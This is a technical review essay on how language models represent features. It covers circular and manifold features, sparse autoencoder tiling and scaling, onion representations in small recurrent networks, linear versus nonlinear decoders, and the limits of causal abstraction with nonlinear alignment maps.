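Engels and colleagues originally called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The title led to a debate about the word "linear", which included a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The objection is that a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, and the activation vector is still a sum of terms Vᵢfᵢ, each a matrix multiplied by a feature. The circle is therefore evidence against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not against linearity in this broader sense.

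Engels and colleagues agree, and the final title includes "One-Dimensionally Linear". The correction narrows their conclusion, which still counts against the idea that a list of single directions describes each feature separately. If the day of the week is one two-dimensional feature, the data could determine its plane uniquely without favouring any particular pair of directions within it.

### What the definition leaves open

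Whether a feature is reducible depends on the data as well as the network. For example, latitude and longitude are independent only for some distributions of places. In texts mainly about Europe and North America, they are dependent because the North American places tend to lie further south. The same activations for the same places could therefore count as two features in one collection of texts and as one in another.

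The same problem arises with numbers. If all numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common, whether a number is odd is independent of its remainder after division by 5, so the parts of the helix with periods 2 and 5 are separable. In a collection of prices, many numbers end in 0, 5 or 9, so the two properties are dependent and those parts of the helix are not separable.

The exact definition also makes the days of the week reducible. A line through the points for Thursday and Friday passes through none of the other five days. If each day is an exact point, one can choose axes so that b is zero for Thursday and Friday and nonzero for the rest, which fits the formula for a mixture. The same is true of any feature with a finite number of exact values. The days of the week can therefore be irreducible only to a degree.

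The ε-mixture index is a matter of degree, with no natural cut-off between a set of separate features and a single two-dimensional feature. With ε at 0.1, the index is 0.67 for three equally common points at the corners of a triangle, 0.29 for seven points on a circle and 0.22 for a continuous circle. A cluster's rank also depends on how one combines the indices. When Engels and colleagues tried another ranking of the GPT-2 clusters, the months fell from 28th place to 105th.

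They also considered a definition based on what the model does, under which a representation is irreducible if it cannot be split into parts without changing the model's answers on a given task. They did not adopt it as their main definition because it requires choosing the task in advance, and they wanted to search without knowing what they would find. The two definitions can disagree. For example, a circle of months could pass every statistical test for irreducibility in a model that only uses it to look up the number 8 for August.

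## Feature manifolds and the counting of features

Time of day, hue and a person's age vary continuously, unlike the day of the week, which has only seven values. A network may represent a continuous property along a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a feature manifold. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of quantities needed to specify a point on it, and the subspace it occupies can have more dimensions. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single angle specifies each point, but it occupies a two-dimensional plane.

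Suppose a network represents the time of day as an angle on a unit circle. A sparse autoencoder could divide the circle into N equal arcs and give each arc a latent that is active only there. If each latent's direction points to the middle of its arc, the squared error at any point is sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the point and the active latent's direction. The average over the circle is about π²/(3N²), or 3.3/N².

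| Latents | Time each latent covers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 0.032 |
| 100 | 14 minutes 24 seconds | 0.00033 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 0.0000033 |

Every latent in all three dictionaries has a single meaning. When a discrete concept splits, the process could stop once every case has its own latent, but here one can always divide the arcs again and reduce the error further. The circle therefore has no natural number of monosemantic units. Choosing a number still doesn't determine the dictionary, because rotating all ten directions by the same angle leaves the error unchanged. A latent might cover 1:00 to 3:24 or 2:00 to 4:24 equally well.

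In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a set of values with distances between them. A feature that is either present or absent has one value, whereas the time of day has a circle of values. They assume that each value has its own direction and that directions change continuously with the values. The shape in activation space then has the same topology as the set of values, so a circle of values produces a loop. Under this definition, the time of day is one feature, however many latents represent it.

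To test this, they looked at how GPT-2 Small represents the years of the twentieth century. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The distances fitted less well, because recent years were further apart than older ones. When they replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year (GPT-2 came out in 2019), distances along the curve fitted with a correlation of 0.99. The evidence for this scale is weaker than the evidence for the order, because they tried it only after the simpler scale failed.

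### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the lengths itself.

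The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each number of characters since the last line break, they averaged the model's activations in an early layer. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. The character count is therefore represented by a one-dimensional curve that spans about six dimensions. When they replaced an activation's position in this subspace with the average for another count, the model's prediction about the line break changed.

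A linear probe could also predict the count from these activations, with an R² of 0.985. Someone who saw only this result might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

Ten latents in a large crosscoder dictionary each cover part of the curve. One is active between roughly 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. For most counts, two latents are active. Together the ten reconstruct all 150 averages quite closely, though the reconstructed curve has slight kinks near the latents' own directions.

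The model also represents the width of earlier lines on a curve, and attention heads compare the two. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's activation by another, then uses the dot product of the results as a score for how much information to take from the earlier token. Circles give a simplified version of the comparison. Put a count of i characters at the angle ωi and a width of k characters at the angle ωk. If the head rotates the count by a further ωε, the score is

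cos(ω(i + ε − k))

The head's score is highest when k − i = ε, meaning that ε characters remain, whatever the line width. A single direction could not produce this pattern, because the score would be proportional to i × k. A count of 45 would give 2,250 on a line of 50 characters and 6,750 on a line of 150, even though only the shorter line is about to end.

In Haiku, the directions for character counts and line widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before one attention head's matrices transformed them. Afterward, the similarity reached nearly 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A single head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the model distinguishes the two by summing the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

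Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The curve makes the comparison simpler to describe, since one rotation replaces a long list of interactions between latents for counts and latents for widths. But they could look for the curve only because they knew which quantity varied along it, and many properties are harder to parametrise.

They also found evidence that tilings are less arbitrary than the time-of-day example suggests. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, and they call these ranges canonical in some sense. They suspect that the start of the line anchors the first range. A circle has no such starting point. Some splitting still occurred. Three latents were active over the same stretch of about 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at every line width, one mainly on wide lines and one mainly near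 the end of a line.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

An autoencoder could also represent a manifold without tiling it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each activation vector is a sum of points, one from each manifold present. It counts a manifold as captured if one small group of latents accurately reconstructs every point on it. The group can have no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions.

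An idealised sparse decoder provably captures a manifold under three conditions. The reconstruction error must be low, some group of k latents must span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, and any two directions in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle in a plane, the limit is 1/3. Ten latents spaced evenly around a circle far exceed this limit, because neighbouring directions are 36° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.81.

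If there are more latents than the subspace has dimensions, different latents can become active on different parts of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when the parts share almost no latents, and dilution when they share many but no small group of latents covers the whole manifold.

Capture, shattering and dilution all occurred in autoencoders trained on synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when about four latents could be active at a time. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more, they became diluted.

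They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For manifolds such as days, colours, temperatures and years, they built up a group of latents by repeatedly adding the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the group was much larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. The autoencoders had therefore preserved the shapes but spread them over many partly redundant latents. This result is an average over manifolds and autoencoder designs in a single layer, so some manifolds may be spread over fewer latents.

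Many dictionaries had latents for the last digit of the year, each active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Ten latents for digits and ten for decades are enough to identify all 100 years, as with separate latents for colours and shapes. A latent for years ending in 4 has a clear meaning, but the points that activate it are scattered along the whole curve instead of falling within a narrow range.

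Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different tilings of the same manifolds could explain why autoencoders trained from different seeds learn different latents. This may be part of the explanation, but some unshared latents, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, don't look like pieces of a curve.

### Where the extra latents go

If an autoencoder can always improve by tiling a manifold more finely, making it larger may not reveal many new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocating N latents among features. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, the total loss is

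p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ is the loss on inputs with that feature. When a feature is simply present or absent, one latent is enough and more would not help, so N latents cover the N most common features. On a manifold, each further latent can reduce the loss a little more. The best allocation may then add latents to a common manifold while rare features have none.

Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. They also simulated a case where the most common feature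 was a manifold and all others were either present or absent. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

Simple curves are unlikely to cause this. The error on the time-of-day circle falls as 1/N², so β is 2 and extra latents soon stop being worthwhile. By the same reasoning, tiles on a manifold of D intrinsic dimensions shrink in width as N^(−1/D) and the error falls as N^(−2/D), so β is 2/D. With α at 0.5, β would be smaller than α only if D were greater than 4. Michaud and colleagues found very slow improvement on spheres of six to eight dimensions, with β at about 0.05.

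Their experiments also give a reason for optimism. When the intensity of a feature varied, so that points lay at different distances from the origin, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from new latents after about two per dimension, probably because their latents activate when a dot product exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent responds to points within 26° of its direction at a distance of 1 and within 63° at a distance of 2, so it can't be limited to a narrow arc. This protection may not extend to TopK autoencoders, which compare latents with one another and so can select by angle.

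Fine tiling should also leave many latents with nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues found few of these in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary, whenever a latent's nearest neighbour had a similarity above 0.97, that neighbour was dead. They leave open whether real autoencoders waste many latents on manifolds.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of geometry in 844 autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they measured how quickly reconstruction error fell as dictionaries grew. The intrinsic dimension and curvature of the layer's activations helped predict this rate better than the layer's depth alone. In a controlled experiment with 150 synthetic manifolds, intrinsic dimension determined how fast the error fell, and curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

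The effect of dimension agrees with the estimate above. The evidence for a permanent "wall" is weaker, because most Gemma layers had too few dictionary sizes to show whether the error was approaching a limit. Curvature alone need not create such a limit, since the error on a circle keeps falling towards zero. The measurements also describe all of a layer's activations together, so they don't show how many latents each feature receives.

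### Why representations form curves

Curves and circles can arise from the statistics of text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. If wᵢ is the direction for word i and fᵢ is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, the output for word i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

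The sum in the middle is interference from other words. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, interference is mostly noise to suppress, but it can help when words tend to occur together. "Christmas" is more likely when "December" is present, so a positive dot product between their directions improves the reconstruction on average. The autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly on its own, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing it.

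In one experiment, the data were word lists in which the twelve months were separate features by construction. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, so principal component analysis of the lists arranges the months in a circle before any training. The directions learned by an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions also formed a circle, but in wider autoencoders the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. Separate features can therefore produce a circle, so a circle is not enough to show that a network has one two-dimensional feature.

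Correlation isn't necessary for such shapes. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities occurred together more often than others. The network still learned a map. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it hadn't been fitted on with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the network's internal directions for the coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants. Here it makes sense to count two features, how far north a city is and how far east. These axes also suit the task better than rotated ones, because the answers are compass directions.

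Modell and colleagues suggest why curves might bend into more dimensions than they seem to need. The next layer begins with a weighted sum, so it can directly use only quantities that are linear in the activations. For a number z between 0 and 1, an arc in a plane is enough to make z available, but making every polynomial in z up to degree p available takes a curve that extends through p + 2 dimensions. This explains why bending would be useful, but it doesn't show that training bends curves for that reason.

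### Groups of latents as units

If a manifold's latents make sense only together, the natural unit is the group. Engels and colleagues formed groups from latents with similar directions, but latents for the same manifold can also be perpendicular or, on opposite sides of a circle, point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a pattern of active latents is proportional to

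exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. Each hᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active in general. Each coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents occur together (if positive) or exclude each other (if negative) once the other latents are taken into account. Latents that jointly span a manifold have positive couplings, and latents that tile separate parts of it have negative ones. Bhalla and colleagues group latents whose couplings are strong, whatever their sign.

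In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings separated the three groups clearly, but similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, also worked well. When applied to a whole dictionary for Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers still call this kind of analysis a workaround, because latents that respond to several properties make the couplings less distinct.

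Counting the subspaces that groups of latents span, instead of the latents themselves, makes the count much less arbitrary. Dictionaries with 10 and 1,000 latents for the time of day would give the same plane for the circle, and so would two tilings that differ by a rotation. But one still has to choose the number of subspaces and the dimension of each. Couplings come in all strengths, so lowering the threshold merges groups. The six dimensions of the line-length curve also depend on a cut-off, since six components capture 95% of the variance among the average activations but only 82% among the directions of probes trained to predict the same counts. Modell and colleagues also found that the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B bend into a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

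How to divide the subspaces can also depend on whether the division is based on the data or the computation. Haiku represents both the number of characters already in a line and the number remaining, which always add up to the line's width. If all the texts in a dataset have the same line width, each number determines the other, so a statistical test for independent parts, like the one Engels and colleagues used to define irreducible features, would classify them as one feature. But the model computes them at different stages, and Gurnee and colleagues could change its decision about a line break by intervening on either one.

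## Nonlinear representations and the meaning of "linear"

Circles and curves count against the claim that every feature has a single direction, but that is only one of three claims people make when they call a representation linear:

- Features are one-dimensional, so each has one direction in activation space.
- Features combine by addition, and intensity is scale. The activation vector is a sum with one term per feature, and a stronger feature contributes a longer copy of its term.
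- Features are linearly readable. A weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, gives the strength of each feature.

In his 2024 note on the word "linear", Chris Olah emphasized addition and scaling. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) read him as allowing features with several dimensions, as long as they add and scale.

A successful linear probe doesn't prove that a feature has one direction, as the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. Representing features as vectors that add together also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that networks embed features linearly, and that a linear decoder can recover them.

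### Storing a sequence by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a stranger case than a circle. They tested the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks encode all concepts as directions. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that read one token at a time and keep everything they have read in a single vector. Gates control how much each new token changes each entry of this vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. During repetition, each token a network produced became its next input.

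The smallest networks learned what Csordás and colleagues call an onion representation. Each token has the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and its position determines how long its vector is. In a simplified version, the first token has length 1 and each later token is 0.4 times as long as the one before. Let the tokens A and B have perpendicular directions. The sequence B, A, B then gives

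h = 1b + 0.4a + 0.16b = 0.4a + 1.16b

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest entry, subtracts that token at its known length, and looks again:

| Entry for A | Entry for B | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.16 | B | 1 from B |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | A | 0.4 from A |
| 0 | 0.16 | B | 0.16 from B |

This works for any factor below 0.5. With a factor of 0.4, the later tokens add up to less than 0.67, so they can't outweigh the first. With a factor of 0.6, the sequence B, A, A, A would give A an entry of 1.18, and the network would wrongly start with A.

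The vector is still a sum, so addition still holds, but scale no longer represents intensity. Increasing 0.4b to 1b moves B from second place to first without making the token any more B-like.

Linear reading fails too, as two-token sequences show. Suppose a probe gives weight u to the entry for A and weight v to the entry for B, and should score a sequence higher when its second token is B. The sequence A, B must then score higher than A, A:

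u + 0.4v > 1.4u, so v > u

It must also score higher than B, A:

u + 0.4v > v + 0.4u, so u > v

No weights satisfy both conditions, and adding a constant to every score doesn't help.

### Evidence for the onion

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the vector and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from a second sequence and checked whether the network's output changed at exactly those positions. When this test failed in smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

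That failed in the smallest networks too, so the researchers looked at the gates. In a 1,024-dimensional network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which reserved separate coordinates for separate tokens. In a 64-dimensional network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the vector at a smaller scale than the one before.

They therefore designed an intervention for the onion. It learns a vector e for every token and a scale s for every position. To replace token A with token B at position j, it adds

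sⱼ(e_B − e_A)

The scale depends mainly on an exponential function of position, and each coordinate can have its own rate of decay. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the right sequence.

| Intervention | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
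| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Without the exponential decay, the onion intervention reached only 21%.

As the bottom row shows, the onion intervention also works in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each token. Csordás and colleagues suggest that its different rates of decay let it imitate sharply closing gates. Its success therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion. The evidence that the small networks do is the failure of the linear interventions and the pattern of the gates.

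The linear interventions might have failed because the search for subspaces works badly in small networks. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, and so could not remove one layer of the onion at a time. In a 64-dimensional network of this kind, the intervention on pairs worked 95% of the time and the onion intervention only 41%, so the search can find linear subspaces in a network this small.

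This control also complicates the explanation based on network size. Csordás and colleagues point out that separate directions for every token in every position would require about 300 directions, whereas an onion needs only 30. But the network without feedback solved the task with linear subspaces at 64 dimensions, so 64 were enough, though it had trouble at 48. Feedback made the onion possible, though a lack of room may have favoured it.

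They also trained probes to read the whole sequence from the 64-dimensional vector. A linear probe got 1% of sequences right, a nonlinear one got 4%, and one that peeled off the layers got 97%. They conclude that a decoder without feedback can't read an onion representation. This is too strong as a general claim, because the peeling probe also computes its answer from the vector alone. The vector contained the information, but the other two probes failed to learn the procedure for extracting it.

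### Onions in language models

Csordás and colleagues had reason to believe that transformers could learn onions, but did not test this. They argue that large language models are also under pressure to compress, because they have far more features than dimensions. However, an onion suits reading a sequence in order or in reverse, and they concede that it can't provide general storage. Onions are also less useful to a transformer because its attention heads can look back at earlier tokens instead of relying on one vector for the whole sequence.

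A year later, Sutter and colleagues cite the onion alongside different kinds of evidence from language models. They mention circles for weekdays and helices for numbers, which are compatible with addition. They also cite a 2021 result by White and colleagues that nonlinear probes recover syntactic structure better than linear ones with the same number of parameters. That result concerns linear readability and doesn't show that magnitude encodes position.

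Haider and colleagues found that news categories occupy different ranges of one Llama neuron's activation. This is a little closer to the onion, because the meaning of an activation depends on its size. But the ranges overlap, and the study did not show that the neuron stores several items at once, as the onion does, for later computation to separate. The onion is a good counterexample to the claim that all networks represent everything linearly, but it is much weaker evidence about the features of a language model.

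### What counts as readable

Whether a feature is "in" a vector can depend on the decoder even without an onion. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example. Two independent features, each present with probability p, share one dimension with opposite signs, as in a benign collision:

h = x − y

Here x and y are 1 when the features are present and 0 otherwise. A decoder with a ReLU estimates x as ReLU(h) and y as ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². The variance of x is p(1 − p), so the decoder explains a share of

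R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

For a feature present on 10% of inputs this is 0.89, and for one present on 1% it is 0.99.

The best linear decoder explains exactly half the variance, however rare the features are. Half the variance of h comes from x and half from y, and rescaling h can't remove the half from y. Someone who tested this dimension with a linear probe might conclude that it represents both features poorly, although one ReLU is enough to read them almost perfectly.

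The number of features in a layer also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues define a layer's packing degree as the number of overlapping features that a permitted decoder can read within a chosen tolerance, divided by the number of dimensions. In this example, when features are rare and the tolerance is strict, the packing degree is two with a ReLU decoder and zero with a linear one.

A linear decoder can still read more features than a layer has dimensions, if the layer is wide enough. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* examines how wide the layer has to be. Let n be the number of features, k the largest number present at once, m the width of the layer and ε the largest permitted error. The features may be positive or negative, with strengths of at most 1, and one fixed linear decoder must work for every possible combination.

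Random directions give a good idea of the answer. The largest overlaps among n random directions are roughly √(log n / m). In the worst case, the interference from k features all pushes in the same direction and adds up to about k√(log n / m). Keeping this below ε takes a width of about

m ≈ k² log n / ε²

The paper proves that this width is sufficient, up to a constant factor, and that no other choice of directions does much better. When k is at most on the order of log n, and for a fixed ε below ½, the width m must be at least proportional to (k² / log k) × log(n/k). This lower bound holds because the decoder and encoder together form an n × n matrix close to the identity. A matrix that close to the identity must have a high rank, and its rank can't exceed m, so m must be large.

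A decoder based on sparse optimisation instead looks for feature strengths that reproduce the activation vector with as few active features as possible. For suitable directions, it recovers the strengths exactly with a width proportional to k log(n/k). The table compares how the two requirements grow for a million features. It leaves out constants and the factor 1/ε², so the numbers are not actual widths.

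| Features present at once (k) | Linear decoder: k² log n | Sparse optimisation: k log(n/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 345 | 61 |
| 10 | 1,382 | 115 |
| 20 | 5,526 | 216 |

Doubling the number of features active at once roughly quadruples the layer width needed to read them linearly, but slightly less than doubles the width needed to recover them by sparse optimisation. Linear readability is therefore a much stronger requirement than linear embedding, although for a fixed number k of active features, the number of features that even a linear decoder can read grows exponentially with the layer's width.

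The quadratic width requirement comes from requiring success on every combination. For most combinations, some overlaps are positive and others negative, so the interference partly cancels and grows like √k instead of k. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that for a fixed set of active features, a width proportional to k log n is enough for linear reading with high probability. A network that works well on typical inputs may therefore not need a nonlinear code to save room.

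These results also don't settle which decoder is appropriate for interpreting a network. Sparse optimisation may recover a feature that the network's next layer can't use, because a layer doesn't search for the sparsest explanation of its input. A linear probe can miss a feature that the next layer can use, as the example of two features in one dimension shows, because that layer may well have a ReLU.

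### Matching a network to any algorithm

If linear decoders are too restrictive, one could allow more powerful ones, but Sutter and colleagues show that putting no limit on their power causes problems. They study causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a part of the network's activations that plays the role of an intermediate variable in the algorithm, such as whether two shapes match. They run the network on one input, replace that part with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if they changed the variable in the algorithm. The share of swaps that give the expected output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

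The relevant part doesn't have to be a group of neurons, so researchers transform the activations with a reversible alignment map, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and transform the result back. Researchers usually also require the map to be linear, like the rotations that Csordás and colleagues learned, but the definition of causal abstraction allows nonlinear maps too.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, a perfect alignment map exists for any network and any algorithm for the task, under five conditions:

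1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons for the steps of the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. A countable set of inputs, even with all the swaps in earlier layers, produces only countably many activation vectors, but there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore assign numbers so that no two activation vectors share a value in any coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input and any earlier swaps, so one can look up the value of whichever variable that coordinate is supposed to represent.

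Swapping a coordinate produces a combination of serial numbers from two different inputs. If this combination never occurs in normal use, the map back to activations can still send it anywhere. The serial numbers determine what the algorithm would output after the swap, so the map sends the combination to an activation vector that makes the network produce that output. The third condition guarantees that such a vector exists, and there are enough of them to give every combination its own, which keeps the map reversible.

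We can't learn from this map how the network solves the task. The algorithm is in the lookup table, and the network only has to turn the chosen vector into an output. The theorem's conditions are fairly mild, but not every network meets them. ReLUs can destroy information, for example, and Sutter and colleagues' proof that transformers preserve it covers only transformers at initialisation that compute with exact real numbers. The theorem also covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. Among those algorithms, a perfect match is not evidence for one over another.

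### Random networks that pass the test

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the two names repeat in the same order.

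With a nonlinear alignment map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. It could also be aligned with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, although these had never learned the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases, and the problem is wider in practice than the proof suggests. The alignment map is a neural network trained on the right answers, and it can supply abilities that the language model lacks.

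In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy on the task began to rise only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave a nearly perfect match from the start. With a linear map, the match followed the model's accuracy much more closely and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

A smaller experiment shows how the choice of map can change a conclusion. A three-layer network had to decide whether the vectors matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, agreement with the network was almost perfect in every layer, so the comparisons no longer appeared to be concentrated in the earlier layers. One algorithm, which starts by copying the first vector, stayed at about 50% agreement whichever kind of map was used. Sutter and colleagues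 attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map, because further tests suggested that the network contained the information.

### Ways to restrict the map

Researchers have to restrict the map somehow, but requiring it to be linear assumes part of what they want to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear representations because the linear map's accuracy closely matches the model's, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may partly learn the task.

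The most natural objection is that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, so researchers should test whether a map works on new cases. Sutter and colleagues largely accept this. Their nonlinear maps worked on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. A map that corresponded to the network's own variable for the order of names should have worked for any names. This test is useful, but it depends on choosing the right kind of new case.

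A similar argument about probes suggests other remedies. A powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations. Researchers responded by testing how well a probe could learn arbitrary labels, or by weighing its accuracy against its complexity. They still have to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

Researchers disagree even about what linear interventions show. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that changing a subspace can alter a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, making the subspace seem to control a feature when it doesn't. Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may be artefacts of how researchers evaluate the interventions, and that they depend on the definition of causality.

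A better reason than convenience for using linear maps is that the network's next layer also begins with weighted sums. But the same reasoning equally justifies a decoder with a ReLU if the network's next step includes one, or a decoder that removes tokens one at a time if the network does so. The case for the onion in small GRUs is stronger than a good score from a flexible map, because the gates show how the network creates the onion's layers.

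### Regions instead of directions

The ReLUs in a network also divide activation space in a way that doesn't depend on directions. Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none switches, the rest of the network computes a fixed linear function plus a constant. The activation vectors that share one pattern of on and off form a region with flat sides, called a polytope. In 2022 Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed the "polytope lens", which treats these regions as the units to interpret.

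In the example of two features that share one dimension, the decoder's two ReLUs divide the line at zero. When h is positive, it is the strength of one feature, and when h is negative, −h is the strength of the other. Interpreting each side of zero separately is appealing because each side has only one meaning, although the dimension as a whole has two.

Polytopes would also satisfy the demand for uniqueness, because the network's weights fix their boundaries exactly. But a layer of 512 ReLUs can have up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, activation patterns, so most polytopes will never contain an activation vector from real text. Many boundaries will also make little difference to the output. To get a usable list, researchers have to group similar polytopes, and then they again need a standard for which differences matter. Many current language models use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so their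 activation spaces have no exact boundaries of this kind.

A less strict approach is to look for regions in the activations themselves. Costa and Tolooshams cite work by Shafran and colleagues (2026) among newer methods that extract features locally. In its simplest form, a local description assigns each activation vector to a region r and writes

h ≈ cᵣ + Vᵣf

where cᵣ is the centre of the region and the columns of Vᵣ are a few directions that apply only there. For the days of the week, there might be seven regions, with local directions for how an activation varies within each day. This avoids having to decide whether the seven days form one circular feature, but researchers have to choose the number of regions and the number of directions in each.

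Costa and Tolooshams note that a sparse autoencoder's encoder is a linear function plus a constant as long as the same latents are active. Like region-based methods, an autoencoder therefore divides activation space into regions, one for each set of active latents. But its regions share directions, so a latent for "dog" can keep its meaning whether or not a latent for "collar" is active.

Sharing matters when features combine freely. The GRUs had to be able to store any of 30⁹, or about 20 trillion, sequences of nine tokens. A separate region for each sequence would distinguish them all, but the simplified onion describes the same sequences with 30 directions and nine lengths.

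## The strong feature hypothesis and goals that need no unique set

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith questions whether any list of features, however one counts them, could describe everything a network does. Smith worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, but wrote the essay in his own name.

### Two forms of the hypothesis

Smith calls a direction in activation space an atom and keeps the word "feature" for what the direction represents. He distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent some or many of their features as atoms, from a strong version, in which they represent all or the vast majority this way. He considers the weak version well supported. Further examples of linear features can provide little evidence for the strong version, because researchers find them with methods that look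 for directions.

The strong version leaves open whether people can understand the atoms. Smith uses the term "monosemanticity assumption" for the further claim that each atom has a meaning people can understand in isolation. Together, the two claims make up the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network's whole computation.

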